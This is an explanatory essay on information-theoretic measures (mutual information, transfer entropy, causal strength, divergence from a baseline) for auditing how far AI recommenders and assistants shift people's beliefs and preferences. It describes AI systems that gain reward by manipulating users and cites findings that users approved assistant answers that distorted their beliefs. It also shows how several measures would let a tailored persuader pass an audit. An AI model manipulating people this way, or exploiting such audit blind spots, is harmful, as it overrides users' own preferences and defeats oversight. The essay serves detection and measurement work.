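# Mutual information as a measure of a system's influence on human beliefs and preferences

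## What the measure says and why it was proposed

Mutual information is a quantity from information theory that measures, in bits, how much knowing one thing reduces uncertainty about another. Researchers who build artificial agents have used it to measure how strongly one agent affects another, and the same calculation can be extended to people. In that case, it measures how much an AI system's actions or statements help to predict what a person believes or prefers some time later. A result of zero means that the two are statistically independent, and a larger result means a stronger statistical dependence.

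The demand for such a measure comes from a weakness in how developers tend to judge chat assistants and recommenders (systems that choose which posts, videos or products someone sees). They score a system by how well it satisfies people's preferences, which they infer from ratings, clicks and viewing time. This works if preferences stay fixed. In *Constructive Alignment*, Kanwal and Tran (2026) draw on psychology and economics to argue that they do not, and that people partly form their preferences during the interaction itself. In one of their examples, a recommender that optimises for immediate enjoyment offers more and more short, fast clips, until its users have less patience for anything long. The users may well be satisfied at every step, so a score for satisfied preferences cannot distinguish a system that respects what people want from one that succeeds by changing it.

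A system can have an incentive to influence people without anyone intending it. *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems* (Carroll, Chan and colleagues, 2023) uses "incentive" to mean only that a behaviour raises the reward a system receives in training. If a recommender earns reward from engagement, and predictable users are easier to engage, then making users more predictable raises its reward. Long horizons give the system more opportunity to change users, since a long series of recommendations might make someone an addict but no single one can. Even with an incentive, a system may not learn the behaviour if training is too short or the data too limited.

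Some evidence suggests that approval and good influence do come apart. Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), in *Who's in Charge?*, examined over 500,000 interactions that users of the assistant Claude had rated. They flagged those with "disempowerment potential", meaning a risk that the user would come away with distorted beliefs, hand over a value judgement, or act against their own values. Users gave the flagged interactions a thumbs-up more often than interactions in general. A risk is not an observed change, though, and nobody knows how the same users would have rated a different answer. The more telling result concerns the few transcripts with signs of actual harm. Where users had taken up false beliefs, ratings were again above average. Where they had acted on the assistant's words against their own values, often with expressions of regret, ratings fell well below it. Approval seems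 to fail as a warning when the person has not noticed the change. (Severe cases were rare: in a separate sample of 1.5 million conversations, even the commonest severe form appeared in fewer than one in a thousand.)

Asking people at a better moment does not obviously solve the problem. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll et al., 2024) considers whether a system should serve a person's past, present or future self, and compares eight ways of defining success when preferences change. Each either risks undesirable influence or makes the system too cautious.

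Measuring influence separately from satisfaction could help detect it, which requires only a figure reliably above zero. Large studies already exist for this purpose. *Measuring AI Systems' Ability to Influence Humans* (Gausen) presents findings from nearly 100,000 people who interacted with AI systems. An auditor might also want to compare two versions of an assistant, which requires the same questions, the same kind of people and the same delay for both. A designer might want to limit a system's effect on its users, which is much more demanding because the number must rise with whatever the limit is meant to prevent.

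Mutual information is a candidate measure of influence in general, not of persuasion or manipulation specifically. Influence here means any causal effect on what a person believes or prefers. Persuasion is influence through reasons that the person can consciously weigh. Manipulation is a contested term for wrongful influence that is neither force nor honest persuasion. *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* (2026) describes it as often covert, and as exploiting weaknesses in how people make judgements.

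### Entropy and mutual information

A is the system's action, treated as a random variable, which means it takes different values with different probabilities. S is the person's state, meaning their beliefs and preferences. S0 is the state before the action, and Sk is the state k steps later. A step may be a message or a month.

The starting point is entropy, the uncertainty of a variable in bits:

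H(S) = −Σ p(s) log₂ p(s)

The sum runs over all the values that S can take. A fair coin has an entropy of exactly one bit. A coin that lands heads nine times in ten has about 0.47 bits, because a guess of "heads" is usually right, and a two-headed coin has none. H(Sk | A) is the uncertainty about the later state that remains, on average, once the action is known. Mutual information is the difference:

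I(A;Sk) = H(Sk) − H(Sk | A)

Suppose a forecaster must state a probability for each answer a person might give, and her penalty is −log₂ of the probability she gave to the answer the person gives. Her lowest achievable average penalty is H(Sk) if she does not know what the system did and H(Sk | A) if she does. The mutual information is the difference between the two. *A Bayesian Framework for Human-AI Collaboration* (2026) generalizes this by defining the value of a signal as the largest reduction in expected loss that it allows. With the forecaster's penalty, known as log loss, that value is the mutual information.

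Mutual information is never negative, and it is symmetric, meaning that knowing A reduces uncertainty about Sk by as much as knowing Sk reduces uncertainty about A. The formula alone therefore cannot establish which of the two influenced the other. Mutual information also cannot exceed the entropy of the action, so a system that only ever chooses between two articles can never score above one bit, however drastically the articles change their readers. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026) relies on the same limit in a different setting, where a designer tells an agent what to aim for, and a message with a fixed length of k binary digits can convey at most k bits about the goal.

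### Two articles

Suppose a system tosses a fair coin for each reader to decide whether to show article X or article Y. A researcher later asks the readers whether they support a certain policy. Of those who saw X, 70% say yes, compared with 50% of those who saw Y. Because the coin alone decided who read what, the gap does not reflect a difference between the two groups of readers. Everyday data rarely rule out such a difference.

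Write H(p) for the entropy of a yes-or-no answer with probability p of yes. Half the readers saw each article, so overall support is 60%, and the uncertainty about a reader whose article is unknown is H(0.6) = 0.971 bits. For a reader of X it is H(0.7) = 0.881, and for a reader of Y it is H(0.5) = 1. The mean of these two is 0.941. So

I(A;Sk) = 0.971 − 0.941 = 0.03 bits, approximately.

That is only 3% of the one-bit maximum, though any campaign manager would consider the effect enormous. Showing a million readers X instead of Y would produce 200,000 more supporters. The number is small because it measures how much knowing which article a person read helps predict that person's answer, and it helps very little. Someone who must guess yes or no without knowing the article says "yes" and is right 60% of the time. Someone who knows the article is right 70% of the time about readers of X and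 50% about readers of Y, which still averages 60%, so the knowledge helps only a forecaster who gives probabilities.

The same formula gives the following values when the details change.

| Support after X | Support after Y | Share of readers shown X | I(A;Sk) in bits |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70% | 50% | 50% | 0.030 |
| 50% | 70% | 50% | 0.030 |
| 65% | 55% | 50% | 0.008 |
| 80% | 40% | 50% | 0.125 |
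| 70% | 50% | 90% | 0.011 |
| 70% | 50% | 100% | 0 |

Halving the gap between the articles cuts the mutual information to about a quarter, and doubling the gap multiplies it by about four. Small effects therefore look tiny in bits, and a reader used to percentage points will misjudge them. The last two rows show that the mutual information also depends on how often the system shows each article. If the system shows everyone X, the action has no entropy and the mutual information is zero, even though X may have influenced many people, because the measure only captures how much the later state varies with the action.

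Swapping the effects of the two articles, as in the second row, doesn't change the mutual information, so the measure doesn't show the direction of influence. It also doesn't depend on what readers would have thought had they seen neither article. If support would have been 50% anyway, then X won people over and Y had no effect. If it would have been 70%, then X had no effect and Y put people off. The mutual information is 0.03 bits in both cases. It would also be the same whether X was a careful summary of the evidence and Y a fabrication, or the other way round.

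The main reason to prefer mutual information to the plain difference of 20 points is that it registers changes that an average misses. For example, readers might rate their support from 0 to 100, with everyone who reads Y ending at 50, half of X's readers ending at 0 and the other half at 100. The average rating is 50 after either article, so comparing averages shows no difference. The mutual information is a full bit, since you can tell from a reader's rating which article they saw. Mutual information also doesn't require states to be measured on a single scale. The state could in principle be a vote, a ranking of ten goods or a paragraph of free text, and the result would still be in bits.

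### Allowing for what the person already thought

People already have views when they use a recommender, and it usually chooses what to show them based on those views. Suppose half the readers support the policy and half oppose it, the recommender shows article X to every supporter and article Y to every opponent, and nobody changes their mind. Every reader's later view then matches the article they saw, so the mutual information I(A;Sk) is one bit, the highest possible score, even though the system changed nothing.

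Conditional mutual information deals with this case. It is the mutual information that remains once a third variable is known, here the earlier state:

I(A;Sk | S0) = H(Sk | S0) − H(Sk | A, S0)

Mutual information conditioned on the reader's earlier view is zero for the recommender just described, because the earlier view already determines the later one. *Information-Theoretic Measures of Influence Based on Content Dynamics* (2012) makes the same contrast for Twitter users. It compares the mutual information between one user's past tweets and another's future tweets with transfer entropy, which also conditions on the second user's own past tweets.

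Conditioning can also raise the mutual information. In the coin-toss example, suppose that half the readers supported the policy beforehand. Of these supporters, 90% still support it afterwards, whichever article they saw. Of the former opponents, 50% support it after X and 10% after Y. Overall support is again 70% after X and 50% after Y, a 20-point difference, because the 40-point difference occurs in only half the readers. I(A;Sk) is therefore still 0.03 bits. But I(A;Sk | S0) is 0.073 bits, the average of 0 for the supporters and H(0.3) − ½[H(0.5) + H(0.1)] = 0.147 bits for the opponents.

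The earlier state is only one of the things that might affect both the system's choice and the person's later view. *Consensus between Epistemic Agents is Difficult* (2022) warns that transfer entropy is based entirely on correlations, and that treating it as a causal measure seems to be a recurring mistake in the literature.

### Where the pieces come from

The formulas are standard information theory, but their use as a measure of influence comes mostly from research on artificial agents. *Influence-Based Reward Modulation for Implicit Communication in Human-Robot Interaction* (2024) traces part of that history, beginning with empowerment, which Klyubin and colleagues proposed as a measure of an agent's control over its own situation. An agent's empowerment is the largest mutual information it could achieve between its actions and what its sensors later register.

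Jaques, Lazaridou and colleagues (2018) applied the idea to influence on other agents in *Social Influence as Intrinsic Motivation for Multi-Agent Deep Reinforcement Learning*. They trained agents to play games together and gave some of them extra reward for influencing others. The influencing agent predicts how a second agent would have responded to each action it could have taken, and averages the predictions. The reward is the divergence between the response to the actual action and that average. In the two-article example, this is 0.031 bits for X, which raises support from 60% to 70%, and 0.029 bits for Y, which lowers it to 50%. The mean is 0.030 bits, which is again the mutual information. Jaques and colleagues prove that the reward equals the mutual information in expectation.

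In one of their games, where agents gather apples, the influencing agent learned to move only when it was heading for an apple and to stand still otherwise. A second agent could therefore learn from its movements about apples outside its own view. This influence was helpful, but Jaques and colleagues concede that influence can also be non-cooperative. They argue that the danger disappears when agents influence each other through messages, because the listener can ignore a message and will act on it only if doing so brings more reward. This argument holds for a listener with fixed goals. It does not cover a person whose preferences shift during the conversation, and those shifts are the reason for wanting the measure.

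The idea that such a number might be used to limit a system comes from writing on AI alignment, the problem of making AI systems act as people intend. *Jan Kulveit's corrigibility thoughts distilled*, for instance, describes using the mutual information between an AI and distant parts of the world, such as an asteroid, to discourage the AI from acquiring resources. Kanwal and Tran want bounds on how far and how fast a system may shift a person's preferences, though they state these bounds in terms of distances between expected preferences and leave the choice of distance open.

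There appears to be no standard test that reports I(A;Sk) for human beliefs and preferences. In 2023 Carroll and colleagues wrote that there was no broadly accepted methodology for demonstrating manipulation by AI systems, even for researchers with access to the model. The nearest existing tool is probably the one Goodall, Luppi and Mediano built from a language model in *Information Dynamics of Language Communication* (2026). It computes a conditional mutual information between what one speaker has said and what another says next, so it measures influence on people's words, which they can repeat without believing. Studies of belief change mostly use units other than bits. *The Hidden Puppet Master* (2026) has people rate their agreement with a statement from 0 to 100 before a conversation with an AI system, and measures how far the rating moves. *How AI Responses Shape User Beliefs* (2025)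 records whether people switch sides and how far they move towards or away from the AI's position. Both record the direction of the change, which mutual information does not.

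## When dependence is causal influence and when it is not

In the two-article example, mutual information measured influence because a coin toss determined the article. Most systems instead choose based on information about the person, and I(A;Sk) can then be at its maximum even though the system has changed nobody, or be zero even though it has changed everybody. Four small examples show how this happens, and each of the usual fixes fails on at least one of them.

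### Four examples

Suppose a music recommender serves equal numbers of jazz fans and rock fans, whose tastes never change. It learns each listener's taste from past listening and plays the matching music. I(A;Sk) is 1 bit even though nobody's taste has changed, because the earlier taste is a common cause of the action and the later state, as it was for the readers who each received the article they already agreed with. Ay and Polani (2006) analyze the same structure abstractly in *Information Flows in Causal Networks*, where two components that both copy a third share one bit but have zero causal flow between them.

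The second system is an assistant that gives every user the same message about a new policy. The users have never heard of the policy, and without the message they would split evenly on it. After the message, 90% support it. I(A;Sk) is zero because the action never varies. To register the change, one has to compare the later views with a baseline, meaning the views people would have held under some other policy of the system, here silence. The usual measure of the distance between two distributions is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, also called relative entropy:

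D(P‖Q) = Σ p(s) log₂ [p(s) / q(s)]

P is what happened and Q is the baseline. For a forecaster scored by log loss, D(P‖Q) is the average extra penalty for predicting with Q when P is true. Here it is 0.9 log₂(0.9/0.5) + 0.1 log₂(0.1/0.5) = 0.53 bits. It would be the same if support had fallen to 10%, so the divergence doesn't show direction either. It is also asymmetric (swapping P and Q gives 0.74 bits), and it is infinite if P gives any probability to an outcome that has zero probability under Q.

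Mutual information is itself an average of such divergences:

I(A;Sk) = Σ p(a) D(P(Sk | a) ‖ P(Sk))

The baseline in this formula is P(Sk), the distribution of outcomes averaged over the actions the system usually takes. A system that always acts the same way never departs from that average, so the assistant scores zero.

Suppose an advertiser has a message that makes tea drinkers switch to coffee and coffee drinkers switch to tea, perhaps by embarrassing each group about its present habit. Half the audience prefers each drink, and the advertiser tosses a coin to decide whether each person gets the message. Afterwards, half of those who got it prefer tea, and so do half of those who didn't, so I(A;Sk) is zero. But if you know a person's earlier preference, whether they got the message determines their later one, so I(A;Sk | S0) is 1 bit. A comparison of the whole audience with a baseline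 of silence also shows no change, since the split is even in both cases. The change is visible among people who started with the same preference, where the divergence from the baseline is infinite if nobody would have switched unprompted and 2.3 bits if 1% would have.

The last system is a political campaign with two pitches, one built on statistics and one on a personal story. The statistics win over half the voters and the story puts them off, while the other half react the opposite way. Without a pitch, half of each group would support the campaign. The system works out which group each voter is in and always sends the pitch that works, so everyone ends up supporting the campaign. I(A;Sk) is zero because support no longer varies. Conditioning on S0, which here includes the voter's group, also gives zero, because everyone in a group receives the same pitch and there is no other pitch to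 compare it with. Both values would still be zero if the right pitch worked only nine times in ten.

### Transfer entropy and directed information

Conditioning on the earlier state gives the right answer for the music recommender and the tea-and-coffee advertiser. The best-known measure of this kind is transfer entropy, which Schreiber, in *Measuring Information Transfer*, proposed in 2000. He wanted to find out which of two fluctuating systems drives the other, and saw that mutual information with a time delay could not separate an exchange between them from a shared history. The transfer entropy from a system to a person is

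T = I(past actions; present state | past states)

It measures how much the system's past actions improve a prediction of the person's state over one based on the person's own past alone. With a single action and a single earlier state, it equals I(A;Sk | S0).

Directed information, which James Massey defined in 1990, adds up similar terms over a whole exchange:

I(A→S) = Σ I(A₁…Aₜ ; Sₜ | S₁…Sₜ₋₁)

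The sum runs over the steps t. As the notebook *Directed Information and Transfer Entropy* (2021) explains, transfer entropy uses a fixed window of past steps, whereas directed information uses the entire history and so grows with the length of the exchange. Directed information improves on plain mutual information when there is feedback. Suppose a user's mood on each of ten turns is a coin toss, and the assistant repeats the mood of the turn before. Its replies reveal nine of the ten moods, so the two sequences have 9 bits of mutual information. But the directed information from assistant to user is zero, because the replies don't help predict later moods.

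When there is feedback, comparing the statistical influence in each direction can still mislead about who is leading whom. Venkatesh, Dutta and Grover (2019), in *Information Flow in Computational Systems*, cite their earlier work on networks with feedback, where the stronger statistical influence can run opposite to the direction a message is travelling. They add that such measures don't directly show what the influence is about.

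The past states also have to capture everything that affects both the action and the later state. If a bank fails overnight, an assistant may bring up the risks of banks in the morning, and its users may trust banks less by the evening. Yesterday's opinions don't reflect the news, so the conditional mutual information can be high even if the assistant had no effect. Schreiber found more transfer entropy from a sleeping patient's heart rate to their breathing than the other way round, but conceded that both could be responding to some outside trigger. He suggested conditioning on a common cause as well, but that works only if one knows the cause and has measured it.

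A badly measured earlier state causes the same problem on a smaller scale. If a survey records the wrong taste for one listener in ten, the music the recommender plays indicates taste more accurately than the survey does. Conditioning on the survey then leaves 0.47 bits of apparent influence, even though the recommender has no influence.

Transfer entropy can also miss influence that runs both ways. An app might play today whatever its listener preferred yesterday, while the listener prefers today whatever the app played yesterday. If one starts with jazz and the other with rock, both alternate daily between the two. A second app and listener might alternate in the same way without affecting each other. The records are identical, and in both cases the listener's past already predicts the listener's present, so transfer entropy is zero. Ay and Polani use an abstract version of this pair of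 cases to argue that no measure computed from the records alone can measure causal flow. *Causation Entropy Identifies Indirect Influences, Dominance of Neighbors and Anticipatory Couplings* (2015) reports a related failure in coupled oscillators, where transfer entropy drops to zero once the two synchronise.

Transfer entropy stays close to zero even when the copying is slightly imperfect. In *Quantifying Causal Influences*, Janzing, Balduzzi and colleagues (2012) let each side copy the other with occasional errors, which makes the true arrangement detectable from data. With an error rate of 1%, their formulas give a transfer entropy of about 0.06 bits, while their own measure of causal strength gives about 0.92 bits. Transfer entropy approaches zero as the error rate does.

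### The critique of conditioning

James, Barnett and Crutchfield (2015), in *Information Flows?*, object to transfer entropy on different grounds. Their main example has the structure of the tea-and-coffee advertiser. One series is random, and the next value of the other depends on whether the two series' previous values matched. The transfer entropy from the first series to the second is 1 bit. They deny that the first series has passed this bit to the second, because the same reasoning would credit it to the second series' own past. That past also predicts nothing alone and predicts the next value perfectly once the first series is known, so the bit comes from the two series in combination.

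They argue that the underlying mistake is to think of conditioning as subtraction. Conditioning on S0 removes the information about the later state that the action and the earlier state share, but it adds the information available only from the two together. For the same reason, transfer entropy can miss an influence. Suppose a woman believes a claim only when her assistant and her friend give the same answer about it, and each says yes or no at random. Her own past and the assistant's answer don't help predict whether she will believe the claim, so the transfer entropy from the assistant is zero. The assistant's influence, a full bit, appears only when we also condition on the friend's answer.

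The later work keeps the criticism and tries to supply what was missing. *Modes of Information Flow* (James, Masante Ayala and colleagues, 2018) divides dependence into three parts. Intrinsic flow is what the action alone reveals about the later state, shared flow is what the earlier state, S0, reveals just as well, and synergistic flow is what only the two together reveal. The paper measures intrinsic flow with an idea from cryptography, the rate at which two parties, one seeing the action and the other the later state, could agree on a secret key that an eavesdropper who sees S0 could not work out. That rate is hard to compute, so the paper uses an upper bound called intrinsic mutual information, which is the lowest conditional mutual information over all possible ways of blurring S0. *Modes of Information Flow in Collective Cohesion* (2020) applies the same bound to groups that move together.

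The music recommender's bit counts as shared and the advertiser's as synergistic. The bound cannot exceed either I(A;Sk) or I(A;Sk | S0). For the two articles, these values were 0.030 and 0.073 bits when supporters of the policy had settled views and opponents did not. At least 0.043 bits were therefore synergistic, meaning that an article's effect on readers depended on what they already thought.

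The critique seems right about where information comes from, but it matters less for measuring influence on people. Everyone who got the advertiser's message changed preference and no one else did, so the message determined whether each person changed. James and colleagues themselves accept that a positive transfer entropy implies some kind of influence. Intrinsic flow is zero for this advertiser, so an auditor who relied on it would approve the campaign. The effect of persuasion often depends on who the person is, and a measure of influence should include such effects.

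### Setting the action from outside

Ay and Polani start from intervention rather than conditioning. Hydrologists trace water through a river system by adding a dye that doesn't occur in the river and looking for it downstream. Similarly, we can choose the action by some means unconnected with the person and see what follows. In Judea Pearl's causal notation, do(a) means that someone has set the action to a, rather than observed the system choose it. P(Sk | do(jazz)) is the distribution of later tastes if everyone hears jazz, including the rock fans, whereas P(Sk | jazz) is the distribution among only those for whom the recommender chose jazz.

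Interventional mutual information replaces the observed distributions with these:

I(A→Sk) = Σ p(a) D(P(Sk | do(a)) ‖ Σ p(a′) P(Sk | do(a′)))

For the music recommender this is zero, which is correct because hearing jazz doesn't turn a rock fan into a jazz fan. It also distinguishes the two apps with identical records. Over a single step, the flow from app to listener is 1 bit when the app and listener copy each other and zero when they alternate out of habit. When a coin or a random number generator already chooses the action, as in randomised studies, observed and interventional mutual information are equal.

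But this quantity is also zero for the advertiser and the campaign, because the advertiser was already choosing at random, and either campaign pitch, if sent to everyone, wins over one type of voter and loses the other. The effect is visible only within groups of people who started out alike. Ay and Polani allow for this by holding another variable fixed, again by intervention. Holding the earlier preference fixed gives the correct value, 1 bit, for the advertiser, but it fails for the campaign because fixing a voter's type also fixes which pitch the system picks.

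Janzing and colleagues criticise the measure for this, and for a stranger consequence. Suppose the campaign's system has no access to a voter's type and instead chooses each pitch by the voter's home town, which determines the type. Setting the type from outside would not change the pitch, and the flow would be 1 bit. The score therefore depends on whether the system used type or home town, even though the same voters get the same pitches with the same results.

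An experimenter can avoid the problem by assigning the pitches at random and computing the mutual information separately for each type. This gives 1 bit for the campaign, but 0 bits for the assistant with the single message, because there is only one action to assign. If the experimenter adds silence as an alternative and chooses between the two with a fair coin, the result is 0.15 bits. The result therefore depends on which alternatives the experimenter includes. It also measures influence in the experiment, where half the voters get the wrong pitch, rather than in the actual campaign, where every voter gets the right one.

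### Causal strength

Janzing and colleagues wanted a measure of what the system actually does. They picture each causal link as a wire and ask how much would change if someone cut it and fed the loose end with random input of the usual kind. Their illustration is a vaccine that works poorly in the elderly, who also ask for it most often. Cutting the link means handing out the same number of doses at random, regardless of age or wishes. For a system that talks to people, it means shuffling the messages among its users. The causal strength is the divergence between what happened and what would happen after the shuffle:

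C = Σ p(s0, a, sk) log₂ [P(sk | a, s0) / Σ p(a′) P(sk | a′, s0)]

For the campaign, shuffling the pitches would cut support from 100% to 50% within each type, so the strength C is 1 bit. Janzing and colleagues prove that C equals I(A;Sk | S0) plus a second term, which is zero when the action is independent of the earlier state. The second term accounts for the campaign's full 1 bit. The advertiser's coin made its action independent of people's preferences, so the second term is zero and the strength equals the conditional mutual information, 1 bit.

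The calculation requires knowing what the wrong pitch would have done, but nobody in the campaign's records received it. Assumptions about such unseen cases can change the answer a great deal. Ay and Polani describe two systems with identical observed behaviour, in which the final component always copies its input. The systems differ only in what would happen if two other components disagreed, which they never do. The information flow is 1 bit in one system and 0.31 bits in the other. Passive data alone therefore can't determine the influence of a perfectly tailored persuader, so someone has to either send a few people the wrong message or guess how they would have responded to it.

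Causal strength also gives unexpected results when there are many messages or many people. Suppose a system delivers the same yes-or-no verdict in three separate messages, and the user goes with the majority. Cutting the link from any one message changes nothing, so each message has a strength of zero, while the three together have a strength of 1 bit. An auditor who tested the messages one at a time would therefore conclude that the system was harmless. Now suppose a coin toss determines the position of a post, and a million followers each adopt that position. The total strength is a million bits, but the mutual information between the post and all their views together is only 1 bit, the entropy of the coin toss.

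One also cannot read the strengths as each cause's share of the outcome. In the campaign example, the link from the pitch and the link from the voter's type each have a strength of 1 bit, but the two links together also have a strength of 1 bit. *Quantifying intrinsic causal contributions via structure preserving interventions* (2020) states more generally that causal strength does not attribute an outcome to its causes, and adds that Janzing and colleagues never intended it to.

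The assistant that sends everyone the same message still scores zero, because shuffling identical messages changes nothing. Janzing and colleagues built this result into their measure by postulating that causal strength must equal mutual information when the action is the only cause involved.

### Realised influence and channel capacity

Mutual information can also miss influence when a system varies its actions a little. Suppose an assistant chooses at random between two messages, with fixed probabilities. One message always persuades, and the other leaves users evenly split, as they would have been anyway.

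| Share of users who get the persuading message | Users who end up in favour | I(A;Sk) in bits | Divergence from an even split in bits |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 50% | 0 | 0 |
| 10% | 55% | 0.093 | 0.007 |
| 60% | 80% | 0.322 | 0.278 |
| 90% | 95% | 0.186 | 0.714 |
| 99% | 99.5% | 0.035 | 0.955 |
| 100% | 100% | 0 | 1 |

The mutual information peaks at 0.32 bits when 60% of users get the persuading message. This peak is the channel capacity, the largest interventional mutual information that any mixture of the available actions can reach. An assistant that sends the persuading message 99% of the time reaches only 0.035 bits. Almost all its users end up in favour, yet its mutual information is well under half that of an assistant that persuades one user in ten and leaves the rest alone. When the action is nearly always the same, knowing it barely helps predict a user's view. We should therefore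 expect a low value both from a system with hardly any effect and from a powerful persuader that almost always sends the same message.

Janzing and colleagues call mutual information the factual influence and capacity the potential influence. They prefer mutual information because capacity can depend on actions that a system rarely or never takes, whose effects are hard to estimate. That preference is sensible for studying natural systems, but someone checking an AI system may have the opposite priority, since a message it has sent twice in a year could be the one to worry about. Still, capacity doesn't measure what the system does. It is 0.32 bits in every row of the table, including the row in which the assistant never uses its persuading message. Empowerment is also a channel capacity, so it measures what an agent could do.

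Capacity also depends on how much information the system has about the person. A campaign that can't tell the two types of voter apart has zero capacity over the vote, because every mixture of pitches leaves support at 50%. Once it knows each voter's type, it can persuade everyone or put everyone off, so the capacity is 1 bit.

The last column of the table rises steadily with the share of users persuaded, as a measure of realised influence should. Divergence from a baseline, computed among people who started out alike, is also the only measure of realised influence considered here that gets all four examples right. The difficulty is in choosing the baseline. If the baseline is a rival assistant that would also have brought support to 90%, the one-message assistant's divergence is zero. A survey taken before the message cannot safely replace a baseline, because views might have changed without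 the message.

In the table below, a measure passes if it is zero for the music recommender and above zero for the other three. Values are in bits. The interventional measures use only the actions the system takes, in their usual proportions. Capacity counts silence as an available action, and the baseline is a system that does nothing.

| Measure | Recommender matches a fixed taste | Assistant sends everyone one message | Advertiser flips preferences | Campaign tailors its pitch |
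|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mutual information | 1, fail | 0, fail | 0, fail | 0, fail |
| Transfer entropy or directed information (here both equal I(A;Sk \| S0)) | 0, pass | 0, fail | 1, pass | 0, fail |
| Intrinsic mutual information | 0, pass | 0, fail | 0, fail | 0, fail |
| Interventional mutual information | 0, pass | 0, fail | 0, fail | 0, fail |
| Information flow with S0 held fixed | 0, pass | 0, fail | 1, pass | 0, fail |
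| Interventional mutual information within groups of equal S0 | 0, pass | 0, fail | 1, pass | 1, pass |
| Causal strength | 0, pass | 0, fail | 1, pass | 1, pass |
| Channel capacity when the system knows S0 (potential influence only) | 0, pass | 0.15, pass | 1, pass | 1, pass |
| Divergence from baseline, whole population | 0, pass | 0.53, pass | 0, fail | 1, pass |
| Divergence from baseline within groups of equal S0 | 0, pass | 0.53, pass | infinite, pass | 1, pass |

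## What counts as a later belief or preference

The examples so far treated the later state, Sk, as a fact that a researcher could look up. In practice, an auditor has to choose what to record as Sk, and that choice can determine whether a system scores zero or close to the maximum.

Suppose a video app tosses a coin for each new user to decide whether to promote short clips or long films. Three months later, 80% of the clip group pick a clip on a free evening, compared with 40% of the film group. When a survey asks what they want to watch more of, the two groups give the same answers. The mutual information between the coin toss and the later preference is 0.125 bits if the preference is what people choose, but zero if it is what they say they want.

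Kanwal and Tran suggest that such results occur because preferences come in layers. They distinguish short-term wants, goals that are means to something else, commitments to being a certain kind of person, and abstract values such as security or benevolence. People hold all of these at once, and the layers can conflict. The app changed its users' short-term wants but may not have changed the other layers.

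Each candidate for the state captures some layers better than others. Stated attitudes are easy to collect and can concern any layer, but they depend on the wording of the question. Choices have consequences for the person, but they also reflect habit, price and the available options. Values probably matter most to people, but they leave many particular choices open, and they change so slowly that a study lasting a few weeks may detect no effect on them.

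Rankings contain more detail, since ten goods can be ranked in over 3.6 million ways. But mutual information does not depend on how far apart two rankings are. If a coin toss decides whether a woman swaps her ninth and tenth favourites, the mutual information between the toss and her ranking is 1 bit. It is also 1 bit if the toss decides whether she reverses the whole list. Kendall's tau, a distance that Kanwal and Tran suggest for comparing layers of preference, is based on the number of pairs ordered differently in two rankings. That number is 1 for the swap and 45 for the reversal.

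The last candidate is a reward function, which gives each outcome a number for how much the person wants it. Software can estimate the function's parameters from the person's choices and then predict what the person would do in new situations. The estimate depends heavily on the assumed model of how people choose.

An auditor can also record several of these together. The action's mutual information with the whole set is at least as high as with any one variable in it, so adding a variable never hides an influence, though it makes the mutual information harder to estimate.

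### When the answer differs from the state

Let Q be a person's answer to a questionnaire. If the action affects the answer only by changing the person's state, the data-processing inequality applies:

I(A;Q) ≤ I(A;Sk)

A person's answer to a survey can carry less information about the action than the underlying belief or preference does, but never more. In the two-article example, 70% of one group and 50% of the other supported a policy, which gave 0.030 bits. If one answer in ten is wrong at random, the survey shows 66% and 50%, and the mutual information falls to 0.019 bits. Apart from sampling error, the true figure is therefore at least as high as the one the survey gives.

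This guarantee fails if the action also changes how people answer. The general relation is

I(A;Q) = I(A;Sk) + I(A;Q | Sk) − I(A;Sk | Q)

The second term on the right is the information the answer gives about the action beyond what the state gives, and the third is the information the answer leaves out. The data-processing inequality applies when the second term is zero. When the second term is larger than the third, the questionnaire overestimates the influence.

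Politeness can produce this result. Suppose an assistant praises a policy to half its users, chosen at random, and then asks all of them for their opinion. Nobody changes their mind, and half of each group support the policy. But 40% of the opponents who heard the praise say they support it to please the assistant. The survey again shows 70% support among users who heard the praise and 50% among the rest, so the mutual information between the praise and the answers is 0.030 bits, the same as if the praise had persuaded people.

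Learned wording can distort the measure more. Suppose a tutoring program teaches half its students, again chosen at random, to write "opportunity cost" where the others write "what you give up". The two groups believe the same things. If the state is a paragraph of free text, the phrase alone reveals who had the lesson, and the mutual information reaches its maximum of 1 bit. Free text can record more of what a person thinks than a yes or no can, but the action can also change it in more ways that have nothing to do with belief.

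The survey might also miss a real effect if the praise persuaded people but made them embarrassed to admit it. An auditor can reduce these problems by having someone unconnected with the system ask the questions in different words, without mentioning the system. A secret ballot or a purchase with the person's own money gives a further check, because people have no reason to be polite in either.

### When asking creates the preference

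The inequality assumes that a state exists before anyone asks about it. Kanwal and Tran cite decades of research suggesting that people often form a preference on the spot. People favour a medical treatment more when they hear its survival rate than when they hear its death rate, though the two figures are equivalent. Their preferences also vary with whether they have to choose between options, rate them or put a price on them. Kanwal and Tran conclude that asking is an intervention. In their equations, both the system's action and the way it asks for input affect the person's next state.

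In any study that conditions on S0, the first survey may create the view it is meant to record. People tend to value an option more after choosing it, and Kanwal and Tran report that this happens most often when the initial preference was weak or uncertain. Someone with no opinion on a policy who ticks "oppose" in the first survey may be harder to persuade afterwards. A researcher can test for this by skipping the first survey for a random half of the participants and comparing their later answers with those of the other half.

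If no single preference lies behind the answers, one option is to fix a question and define the state as the person's answer. The mutual information is then well defined, but only for answers to that question. A better option may be to treat the state as a set of dispositions, meaning how the person would respond to several wordings and kinds of choice. An effect that appears with every wording is better evidence of a changed preference than an effect that appears with only one.

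### Beliefs, plans and final preferences

Suppose a man wants fresh bread and plans to walk to the bakery. An assistant tells him that the bakery is closed, so he goes to the supermarket instead. His belief about the bakery and his plan have changed, but he still wants fresh bread, which we can treat here as a final preference, meaning something he wants for its own sake. If an advert instead puts him off bread and he goes to the supermarket for rice, his destination is the same as in the first case, but his final preference has changed.

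The table shows the mutual information, in bits, when a coin toss decides whether each of many such men gets the message and the message always works.

| What the auditor records | The bakery is closed | An advert puts him off bread |
|---|---|---|
| Belief about whether the bakery is open | 1 | 0 |
| Plan for where to shop | 1 | 1 |
| Final preference for bread | 0 | 1 |

An auditor who recorded only where people shop could not tell the two messages apart. One way to distinguish them is to change the circumstances. If the bakery reopens, the man who had heard it was closed goes back, but the man who stopped liking bread does not. A survey can test for the same difference by asking people where they would shop if the bakery were open.

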